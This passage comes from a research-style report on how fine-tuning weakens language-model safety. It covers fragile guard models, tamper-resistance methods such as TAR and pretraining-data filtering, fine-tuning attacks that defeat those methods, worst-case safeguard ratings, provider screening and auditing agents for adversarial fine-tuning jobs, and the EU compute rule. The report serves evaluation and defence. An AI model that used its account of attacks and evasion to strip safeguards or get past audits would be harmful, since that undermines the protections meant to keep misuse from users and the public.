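The less similar safety data protected the model slightly better, by 3 to 5 percentage points. The published scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a test of 300 requests and a standard error of about 4 points for each difference. The pattern also had exceptions, such as a random set of 1,000 safety examples that gave 56.3%, worse than either chosen set. The paper's headline improvement of 10.33 points comes from runs in which Hsiung and colleagues also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data. The amount of safety training made a larger and more consistent difference than its similarity to the later data.

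Fine-tuning the same model on the same data can give different results, as Fraser et al. found when they varied the random seed. When they repeated the test on a single model, the results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. The random Alpaca sets used by He et al. averaged 13.0% with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.0 points for their most harmful set. A single run on ordinary data could therefore make a risky dose look safe.

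### Guard models

Some developers use a separate guard model to check requests before they reach the main model. Companies may also fine-tune the guard for a field such as medicine or law. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary Alpaca examples for three epochs, or about 188 steps. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, while LlamaGuard-3's rose from 5% to 15%.

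The team suggests that guard models are especially fragile because they concentrate their knowledge of safety in a few internal directions. The evidence for this is weak. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, so Granite Guardian's 85% refusal rate represents 17 refusals. The team also searched the answers for refusal phrases, although guard models are built to label requests as safe or unsafe. Before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard's answers counted as neither a refusal nor compliance. A better test would measure how many harmful requests each guard flags and how many harmless ones it lets through.

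Granite Guardian clearly broke, since every answer after fine-tuning was off-topic or incoherent. But the published distance between its representations of harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero, and so was the similarity of those representations to the original model's. A numerical failure during training could produce the same zeros, and the results table shows no repeat runs. A training penalty that protected the directions linked to safety kept Granite Guardian's refusals at 75%. Anyone who fine-tunes a guard model should still retest it before relying on it, because a failure would expose every model it protects.

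### Variation between prompts

An average can hide serious harm on a few kinds of request. The same team tested WildGuard on four larger sets of prompts, and its overall harmful-response rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The rate rose in 11 of the 22 categories in their table, fell in two and stayed the same in nine. For malware and hacking it rose from 10% to 40%, though judging by the percentages, this category seems to have had only ten prompts.

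Toxicologists try to protect sensitive people as well as the average person, and an evaluator can treat sensitive prompts similarly. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) measures the safety loss on each prompt as the fall in the log-probability of a safe answer. If 95% of prompts don't change and the other 5% each lose 2 units, the average loss is only 0.1. A limit on the average could therefore allow severe damage to one prompt in 20.

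They propose a chance constraint, which limits the share of badly affected prompts:

share of prompts with a loss above τ ≤ α.

In the main experiments, the limit τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05. The count of prompts above the limit changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't use it directly. The method replaces it with a score for each prompt that is 0 when nothing has changed, 1 at the limit, and higher for larger losses. The average of these scores is never less than the share of prompts above the limit. If the next training step would raise the average too quickly, the method makes the smallest change to the step that corrects this.

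They first gave each model extra safety training, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. A classifier estimated the probability that each of 700 test answers was harmful, and the harmful-response rate is the share of answers scoring above 0.4. The table shows the results for Qwen-3.5-4B when the ordinary half of the data was school mathematics. The fine-tuned results are averages over three seeds.

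| Model | Harmful-response rate | 90th percentile of harm probability | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 0.707 | 28.0% |
| After extra safety training | 35.0% | 0.738 | 17.0% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 0.945 | 63.3% |
| After constrained fine-tuning | 36.0% | 0.780 | 26.7% |

The extra safety training shows why the percentile is useful. It lowered the overall rate by 8 points, but the 90th percentile rose slightly, so the worst tenth of answers didn't improve. The constraint then kept harm close to its level before fine-tuning, but greatly reduced maths accuracy. On a simpler task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the constrained model was almost as accurate as the ordinary one.

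The constraint preserves only the safety of the model it starts from. For Llama-3.1-8B, the extra safety training had unexpectedly raised the harmful-response rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the constrained models stayed near that higher rate. The percentiles describe the spread of harm after training. They don't show the change on each prompt, because the worst tenth may contain different prompts before and after. Entesari and Fazlyab's measure of loss on each prompt would be more useful for setting a limit for sensitive prompts. A provider could choose a benchmark response for the worst-affected 5% of prompts and calculate a separate benchmark dose for them.

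The next table lists the spreads that could inform uncertainty factors. The last column, which is illustrative, gives the odds of a harmful answer at the highest rate divided by the odds at the lowest.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Harmful-response rate | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of examples (*DataShield*) | Llama 3 8B, 1,000 Dolly examples | 2.0% to 91.0% | About 500 |
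| Choice of examples (He and colleagues) | Llama-2-7b-Chat, 100 Alpaca examples | 13.0% to 71.0% | 16 |
| Model (*DataShield*) | 10,000 Alpaca examples | 23.8% to 61.8% | 5.2 |
| Set of test prompts (*DataShield*) | Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 Alpaca examples | 34.5% to 61.8% | 3.1 |
| Random seed (Fraser and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B, four epochs on Dolly | 73% to 82% | 1.7 |
| Similarity of safety data (Hsiung and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B, 5,000 safety examples, then Alpaca | 39.7% to 44.7% | 1.2 |

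The choice of examples matters far more than anything else in the table, but its ratio of 500 compares two deliberately chosen extremes, and few ordinary customers would upload either file. The ratio for random seeds comes from only five models and might grow if more were trained. None of these ratios can be used directly as an uncertainty factor, because they compare the harm at one dose, whereas an uncertainty factor divides the dose.

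## Safeguards rated by how much fine-tuning they withstand

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't limit how much others fine-tune it, but can try to make the model harder to damage. Researchers usually measure how much harm a given dose of fine-tuning causes, but to test these safeguards they set a level of harm and measure how large a dose the model withstands before reaching it. A successful safeguard moves the dose–response curve towards higher doses.

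Sunscreen ratings work the same way. A factor of 30 means that skin needs 30 times as much ultraviolet light to redden as it would without the cream. For a model, the equivalent is

protection factor = dose that causes the harm with the safeguard / dose that causes it without.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome enough.

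### Removing the knowledge before training

The largest reported dose of fine-tuning comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They tried to keep a model from learning about biological weapons, rather than training it to refuse questions about them. They compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 biology documents and searched the pretraining data for those terms. The strictest filter discarded every document with two or more of them, or 8.4% of the main pretraining set. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier to keep the harmless ones.

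The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they used subsets of questions that were harder to guess. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on these questions and about as well on other subjects.

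The team attacked the safeguard by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, with 16 examples per step and a learning rate of 0.00002. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of harmful text.

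The filtered models still answered well when the team supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. An attacker with a search tool may therefore need much less fine-tuning than the headline figure.

### Training against simulated attacks

An earlier method tried to protect knowledge that a model already had. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, called it TAR, for tampering attack resistance. The training program repeatedly simulates a 64-step fine-tuning attack, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights to make it work less well. In simplified form, it minimises

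λ × L(weights after the attack) + R(original weights),

where L is high when the attack succeeds, R is high when the model loses general ability, and λ sets the balance between them.

The team tested TAR on a small Llama model with 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on general knowledge and on the biosecurity questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack (average) |
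|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Best earlier method | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR kept most of the restricted knowledge inaccessible but lowered the general knowledge score by almost 13 points. The first version of the paper claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the attacks with the original code in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (first posted in December 2024). They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed. The original paper had reported accuracies near 25% for two of the attacks and about 45% for the third. The highest accuracy across the five new runs was above 60% for all three attacks.

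Other small changes broke the safeguard. TAR seemed to work by making the first few training steps unstable, so raising the learning rate more gradually at the start let the attack succeed consistently. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning also broke it, as the original team had found. For an early version of the model, a different prompt format raised accuracy from about 25% to more than 45% without any fine-tuning.

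Tamirisa and colleagues later traced part of the problem to a software bug that made the test attacks reuse data orders from training. After fixing it, they found that resistance was consistent for 500 steps but variable by 1,000, so the same method's rating fell by a factor of ten.

Qi and colleagues compare a well-defined claim to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would need to list the permitted datasets, training methods and learning rates, and the number of steps.

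The attack on the filtered models used only one learning rate, and converting its 10,000 steps to another rate requires an exponent that nobody has measured. At a learning rate five times as high, the equivalent dose would be 2,000 steps under Haber's rule and 16 steps with the exponent of 4 from the Alpaca runs. That exponent describes the loss of refusal and probably doesn't apply to learning biology, but the gap shows that a step count means little without the other settings.

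### What "withstood 10,000 steps" means

If a safeguard still works when an experiment ends after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, its breaking point is unknown. It could fail at 10,001 steps or at a million. Statisticians call such a result right-censored. These results are common in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. Recording those patients as having died on the last day would understate survival, and leaving them out usually would too.

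Survival analysis uses what each result does establish. Let S(d) be the probability that a safeguard survives a dose d. Each kind of result then contributes a different term to the likelihood, which is the quantity that statisticians maximise to fit a curve:

| Result | Type of censoring | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Still working at 10,000 steps | Right | S(10,000) |
| Working at 500 steps, broken at 1,000 | Interval | S(500) − S(1,000) |
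| Already broken at the first test, after 100 steps | Left | 1 − S(100) |

Most results on ordinary refusal training are left-censored, meaning that even the lowest dose tested was more than the training could withstand. In the 2023 experiments, the lowest dose was ten harmful examples, and it did great damage.

Where researchers test often enough to know roughly when each failure happened, they can use the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

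S(d) = product of (1 − failures / runs still being tested), over all failures up to dose d.

For example, suppose that ten runs attack one safeguard. One breaks it after 100 steps, two after 400 and one after 900. The researchers stop two others at 500 steps and four at 1,000, with the safeguard still working. The estimated survival at 900 steps is

(1 − 1/10) × (1 − 2/9) × (1 − 1/5) = 56%.

The survival rate would be 40% if the two runs that stopped at 500 were counted as failures, and 60% if they were counted as survivors. The method assumes that researchers' reasons for stopping a run are unrelated to how close the safeguard is to failing.

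A rating based on few runs is also uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. If none of four similar runs breaks a safeguard, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. Their graphs show the mean and standard deviation of the four runs, so a reader can't see how the weakest run did.

### Why the weakest result matters most

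A Kaplan–Meier curve describes a typical run, but an attacker can make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has an independent probability p of breaking the safeguard, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% over five attempts and 99% over 20. A safeguard that survives four attacks out of five therefore offers little protection against someone who can repeat the attack.

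Averaging results across attacks can hide the ones that completely defeat a safeguard. The first version of the TAR study averaged 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 28% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 31%, barely above guessing, even though two attacks had fully defeated the safeguard. For this reason, Qi and colleagues argue that security claims should emphasise the worst case. The average is more informative for accidental damage, because an ordinary customer isn't searching for the most harmful settings.

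In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues apply the worst-case approach to 21 open-weight models, using nine attacks. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general-ability test. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 models had special safeguards. One of these safeguards, TAR, lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12, but the TAR model's general-ability score was only 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

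Another safeguard, CRL, shows why accidental and deliberate damage need separate ratings. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the CRL model averaged 0.26 on the harmfulness scale, compared with 0.35 for the same model without CRL. Under the worst deliberate attack, the scores were almost the same, at 0.87 with CRL and 0.88 without it.

Which safeguards look successful also depends on the size of the test dose. The team tuned two safeguards against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data, which at 16 examples per step would include only about 20 harmful examples. One of the two, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither safeguard kept the score below 0.82. Booster may therefore have a real protection factor that is too small to stop a determined attacker.

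A high fine-tuning rating doesn't show that a model is secure. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that people who run a model themselves can also get around its safeguards by manipulating its prompts or internal activity, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

### Willingness and knowledge

The large difference between ten examples and 10,000 steps comes partly from measuring two kinds of harm. A model that refuses may still have the dangerous knowledge, and fine-tuning then only has to restore its willingness to answer. A model that never learned the subject has to learn it from the attacker's data. As a rough illustration,

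useful harmful answers = share of requests attempted × share of attempts that are correct.

Suppose an ordinary model attempts 2% of harmful requests and would get 60% of its attempts right, so it gives useful answers to 1.2% of them. If a few steps of fine-tuning raise its attempts to 90%, it gives useful answers to 54%. A filtered model that gets only 5% of its attempts right would reach 4.5% after the same few steps. To raise that figure further, the attacker would have to teach the model the subject.

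Qi and colleagues used unrelated data to test whether knowledge is missing or suppressed. Fine-tuning on text without the dangerous subject can't teach it, so any knowledge that returns must have been suppressed. TAR failed this test because training on data the method was meant to leave alone restored most of the biosecurity score. The filtered models passed a similar test because fine-tuning on Wikipedia left their scores unchanged.

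Filtering doesn't seem to make refusal itself more durable. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found no consistent gain in resistance. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which need no special knowledge. A developer would therefore need separate ratings for knowledge and willingness, and the willingness rating might be only a few fine-tuning steps.

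Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI measured how far fine-tuning could weaken their refusals and increase their dangerous skills. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. The researchers used reinforcement learning, first to reward compliance with unsafe requests and then to improve the larger model's skill in biology and computer security.

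Fine-tuning reduced refusals to near 0% with no loss of general ability. Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On one test of written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

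Fine-tuning barely changed the security scores. The original model had never refused those tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and its failures came mostly from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools. Overall, the fine-tuned models still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biology data in pretraining, with no clear effect on the model's biology scores. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can learn a fact from the remaining half. The OpenAI result is also censored, because it shows what one team achieved with one budget. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more expert data, better tools or further pretraining on the removed documents might have raised the scores.

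### Rating safeguards by an attacker's effort

An attacker's resources may be a better measure of dose than the number of fine-tuning steps. In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invited researchers to estimate how safeguards degrade as an attacker uses more time, data or optimisation effort. The company, which publishes open-weight models, offered up to $50,000 in credits per grant and said the relation between resources and risk was poorly understood.

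The choice among these measures can change how strong a safeguard appears. Each 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues note that running a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They expect data to be the main obstacle. Creating the public datasets and tests their work relied on cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. An attacker who already has the data would spend much less to break the same safeguard.

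Repeated measurements during each attack would make such estimates easier. *TamperTest* (2026), another testing toolkit, tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and summarises the results in a single "tamper resistance integral". Researchers should publish the full curve as well, because a safeguard that weakens steadily can have the same integral as one that holds for a while and then collapses.

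Thinking Machines also asks whether tests at low budgets can predict what happens at high ones. To find out, researchers would have to continue some attacks until the safeguard fails. Otherwise, they would have no failures from which to estimate the budget at which the safeguard fails.

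## Limits now in force

A fine-tuning service could cap the amount of training, test each finished model, or do both. OpenAI and Microsoft screen the training data and test the finished model, but their published safety rules don't cap the number of training examples or steps. The European Union has a rule that uses the amount of training to decide who must document a modified model.

### What OpenAI checks

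OpenAI's guide requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Both figures are meant to make fine-tuning useful. OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples and advises customers who see no effect with 50 to rethink the task before adding more. The guide sets no maximum. Harmful data can severely damage a model's safety behaviour at these sizes, as Qi and colleagues showed with ten examples.

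OpenAI also screens each training file. The guide doesn't explain how, so the best evidence comes from customers whose files OpenAI rejected. One customer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, quotes an error message about a file with "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerates some violations, but the message doesn't show whether the limit is a number or a percentage. The customer had already run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged almost none. Either OpenAI screens training files more strictly than the public tool does, or it judges each file as a whole.

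Another customer reported in *Fine-tuning blocked* that OpenAI accepted a file for GPT-3.5 but rejected the same file for GPT-4.1 mini and every GPT-4o model. If that is typical, the limit depends on the model as well as the data.

OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold, but doesn't publish the thresholds. It tells the customer which categories the model failed so that the customer can add training data to correct the failures.

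These thresholds limit the response but not the dose. That suits fine-tuning in some ways, because the dose predicts the harm so poorly. In the *DataShield* experiments, fine-tuning one model on 1,000 examples from the same collection produced a harmful-response rate of either 2% or 91%, depending on which examples the team chose. A cap on the number of examples would treat both sets alike, whereas a test of the finished models would easily distinguish them. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, so a cap on each job wouldn't limit the total dose, but a test of the latest model measures the combined effect of every job so far.

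A pass threshold limits the final level of harm, while a benchmark response is a rise in harm from the starting level. Suppose the threshold in one category is 5%. A model that starts at 0.5% could rise by 4.5 percentage points and still pass, while one that starts at 4.5% could rise by only half a point. A provider that wanted to limit safety loss would have to compare each fine-tuned model with the original.

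The tests also cover only the behaviour OpenAI chose to include. GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of harmful requests after Schreiber and Goldstein trained it on insecure code, so a model with emergent misalignment could easily pass a test of refusals. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests.

Safety assessments may also miss checkpoints. OpenAI's guide says that "the resulting model" will be assessed for safety, but it doesn't specify whether this includes the checkpoints saved from the last three epochs, which customers can also use. If harm peaks early and then declines, the final model could pass even though a checkpoint from the same job would have failed.

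### Chance near the threshold

A pass-or-fail test makes mistakes when a model is close to the threshold, and having 13 categories multiplies the opportunities. As an illustration, suppose a provider blocks any model that fails on more than 5% of the requests in a category. One model has a true failure rate of 4% in every category and should pass. Another has a rate of 6% in one category and zero in the others, and should be blocked. If results in different categories are independent, the chances of error are:

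| Requests per category | Blocks the model that should pass | Passes the model that should be blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 10% |
| 5,000 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

With 100 requests per category, the test would nearly always block the safer model, because the model has 13 chances to fail. A provider using so few requests would have to loosen its thresholds to avoid blocking honest customers, and would then miss more of the models it wants to stop. OpenAI doesn't publish how many requests it uses.

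Customers can't easily tell whether a model failed by chance or because the rules changed. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described training GPT-4.1 mini on an old dataset with the same seed and settings as before. The earlier model had passed OpenAI's tests, but the new one failed. A reply on the forum announced that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests that OpenAI was at fault. If OpenAI had published thresholds and failure counts for each category, the customer could have seen how far the model was from passing.

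### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages:

| Date | Who can no longer start a job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

Customers can use a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires the model it was built on. The retirement date for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes either model on the last permitted day will normally be able to use the result for about a week. OpenAI also scheduled a shutdown on 30 November 2026 for its own evaluation tools, which customers could use for the extra testing it recommends.

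OpenAI's stated reasons for closing self-serve fine-tuning concern cost and demand. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email to developers in which the company wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting had become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and that fewer uses required fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention safety, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI thought its checks had failed or that no dose was safe.

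When Sawers wrote in May 2026, customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's. They could also fine-tune open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider tests the result.

### Microsoft's checks

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud and applies its own safety checks, so the rules for fine-tuning a model can depend on which company hosts it. Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only company offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It planned to offer this until at least the end of September 2026 and to keep the fine-tuned models running until 31 March 2027.

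The 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity level. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and blocks the model if the rate of harmful output in any of these categories is too high. Customers can't change either threshold.

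Microsoft's four categories are broader than OpenAI's 13, but they have no equivalent of OpenAI's category for advice on illegal acts. A model that had learned to help with fraud might pass all four. Microsoft also describes its data check in terms of severity, whereas OpenAI's error message refers to the number of violations. A severity limit may stop a file with a few extreme examples but allow one with many mild ones.

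These filters can block useful work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked on Microsoft's forum about a fine-tuning job that had failed because of violent content. The error message gave the figure 70, apparently the number of lines flagged. The organisation needed those examples to build a classifier. Microsoft had already allowed it to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission didn't cover the check on training data. A filter that looks only for violent text would flag both a file that teaches a model to label violence and one that teaches it to encourage violence. It may also reject safety training data, which pair harmful requests with refusals.

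### Tinker's rules on use

Thinking Machines Lab runs Tinker, a platform for fine-tuning open-weight models, and publishes some models of its own. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in July 2026, covers the company's own models and any modified versions of them, whether people download them or use them through Tinker. Tinker users must also accept separate terms of service.

The policy restricts how people use a model but doesn't limit the number of fine-tuning examples, the number of training steps or the learning rate. It bans uses such as making weapons capable of causing mass casualties, writing malicious code and committing fraud. It also makes users responsible for the products they build, and they must tell end users about any known material limitations or risks.

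One clause forbids attempts to "circumvent, disable, or remove" safeguards, but the sentence goes on to mention conduct that the policy prohibits. The clause may therefore cover only people who remove safeguards in order to do something else that is banned. On that reading, researchers could still measure how much fine-tuning a safeguard withstands, which the company invites them to do through its own grants.

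A customer who weakens a model's refusals by accident has made no such attempt, so the clause probably doesn't apply. The duty to disclose known risks might apply, but only if the customer offers the model to end users and has already found the damage. The policy doesn't require customers to check for this damage, and a customer who never checks has nothing to disclose.

### Auditing a fine-tuning job

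In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues found that screening examples one at a time has basic limits as a defence against deliberate misuse. An alternative is to examine the whole fine-tuning job. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to do this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*.

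The agent could read and summarise the training file, question the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt that test to anything suspicious it found in the file. At the end of each audit, it gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and a provider would choose the score at which to block a model.

The team had the agent audit eight models with harmful fine-tuning and five with ordinary fine-tuning, 20 times each. They had trained all 13 through OpenAI's service, and the eight harmful ones had evaded its existing defences. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm, at three false-alarm rates on the ordinary models.

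| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File, questions and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| File, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test, which resembles a provider's fixed set of safety requests, detected fewer than one in five harmful models by itself at a 1% false-alarm rate. Reading the file and adapting the test to it more than doubled the detection rate. Providers that have both the file and the model could therefore learn much more by using them together.

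The main result, 56.2% detection with 1% false alarms, is fragile. There were only 100 audits of ordinary models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. Allowing it raised detection with all tools from 6.2% to 56.2%. Those 100 audits covered only five models, far too few to represent the variety of data that customers upload.

Some of the agent's false alarms may have identified real damage. Egler and colleagues classified models by the purpose of the fine-tuning, so they counted an ordinary dataset as harmless even if it had weakened the model's safety behaviour. They attribute some of the agent's errors to its ability to notice this accidental damage. Flagging an honest customer's model is a mistake if the provider is trying to catch attackers, but it may be what the audit is for if the provider is trying to limit safety loss. They also report that subtle accidental damage remains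 hard to detect reliably.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can overwhelm a large service. If one job in 1,000 were an attack and the agent performed as well as it did in the study, then out of 100,000 jobs it would catch 56 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 1,000 ordinary jobs. Only about one alarm in 19 would indicate a real attack, so the provider would need people to review the alarms before blocking anyone.

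Attackers can also try again. If the audits were independent, someone who submitted three attack jobs would have an 82% chance of getting at least one past the agent. Closing the account after the first alarm would keep that chance at 44%, unless the attacker could open another account.

### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. The Act recognises that another company may fine-tune such a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when that company becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if

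compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed limit instead. For a model with "systemic risk", a class that covers the most advanced models, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission normally presumes that a model belongs in the first class if its compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and in the second if it exceeds 10²³. A model that used more than the threshold for its class would have a higher limit if its compute were known, so not knowing the figure usually makes the rule stricter.

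A common estimate for a language model is

compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed.

For example, fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights for five epochs on 100 examples of 500 tokens each (250,000 tokens in total) takes about 10¹⁶ operations. Meta trained Llama 2 7B, a model of that size, on about 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. A third of that is about 2.8 × 10²², or 2.7 million times the compute of the fine-tuning run.

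The number of weights is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so in full fine-tuning the limit works out to one third of the original number of training tokens. The Commission chose a relative limit because a fixed amount of new data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. The next table compares three fine-tuning runs with the limit, assuming 500 tokens per example for the first two.

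| Fine-tuning run | Tokens processed | Share of original training tokens | How many times larger the limit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples for five epochs, Llama 2 7B | 250,000 | 0.00001% | 2.7 million |
| 50,100 Alpaca examples for one epoch, Llama 2 7B | 25 million | 0.001% | 27,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' biology text, 6.9-billion-weight model | 305 million | 0.06% | 600 |

A customer would have to fine-tune Llama 2 7B on about 270 million examples of 500 tokens each, for five epochs, to reach the limit. Qi and colleagues raised the chat version's harmful-response rate from 0.3% to 80% by fine-tuning it on 100 examples. The calculation only illustrates the scale, because Llama 2 7B was trained with slightly fewer than the 10²³ operations at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

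### What the rule is for

The European Commission's limit determines who has to carry out a provider's duties. For most modified models, those duties are to document the changes, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. They cover only the modification, and the original provider remains responsible for the rest. The Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that companies making minor changes don't need to comply. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples can erode refusals without reaching the limit, but it would be unfair to fault the Commission for this, because a limit low enough to catch every run that might weaken refusal would impose this paperwork on almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

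Compute is also a reasonable measure for that purpose, because a company that uses a third of the original compute has probably added a lot of data that copyright holders and other developers may want to know about. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the limit today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

If a company modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the limit, it must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. That may well be true, but it doesn't mean smaller modifications leave the risk unchanged. Fine-tuning substantially raised gpt-oss's biology scores, for example.

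The Commission's reasoning suggests that the original provider should deal with smaller modifications. If a change is small enough for the provider to foresee, the provider can include it in its own risk assessment, as OpenAI did by fine-tuning gpt-oss before release. For an advanced open-weight model, the assessment would have to cover deliberate attempts to remove refusals, because these need little compute.

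The one-third figure isn't absolute either, since the Commission calls the compute test "indicative". The underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission could therefore decide that a modification below the threshold was significant, although the company responsible would have little reason to expect it.

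The rule may not apply to customers of a hosted service like OpenAI's. It covers a company that modifies a model independently of the original provider, and the Commission notes that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. A customer who uploads a training file to OpenAI never holds the weights, so OpenAI might count as the modifier of its own model, however large the fine-tuning job is.

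The one-third test appears to be unchanged since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments that took effect in July 2026, lists new deadlines and a ban on certain sexual images but no change to the rules for modified models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce providers' duties, including with fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

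## Working out a limit with uncertainty factors

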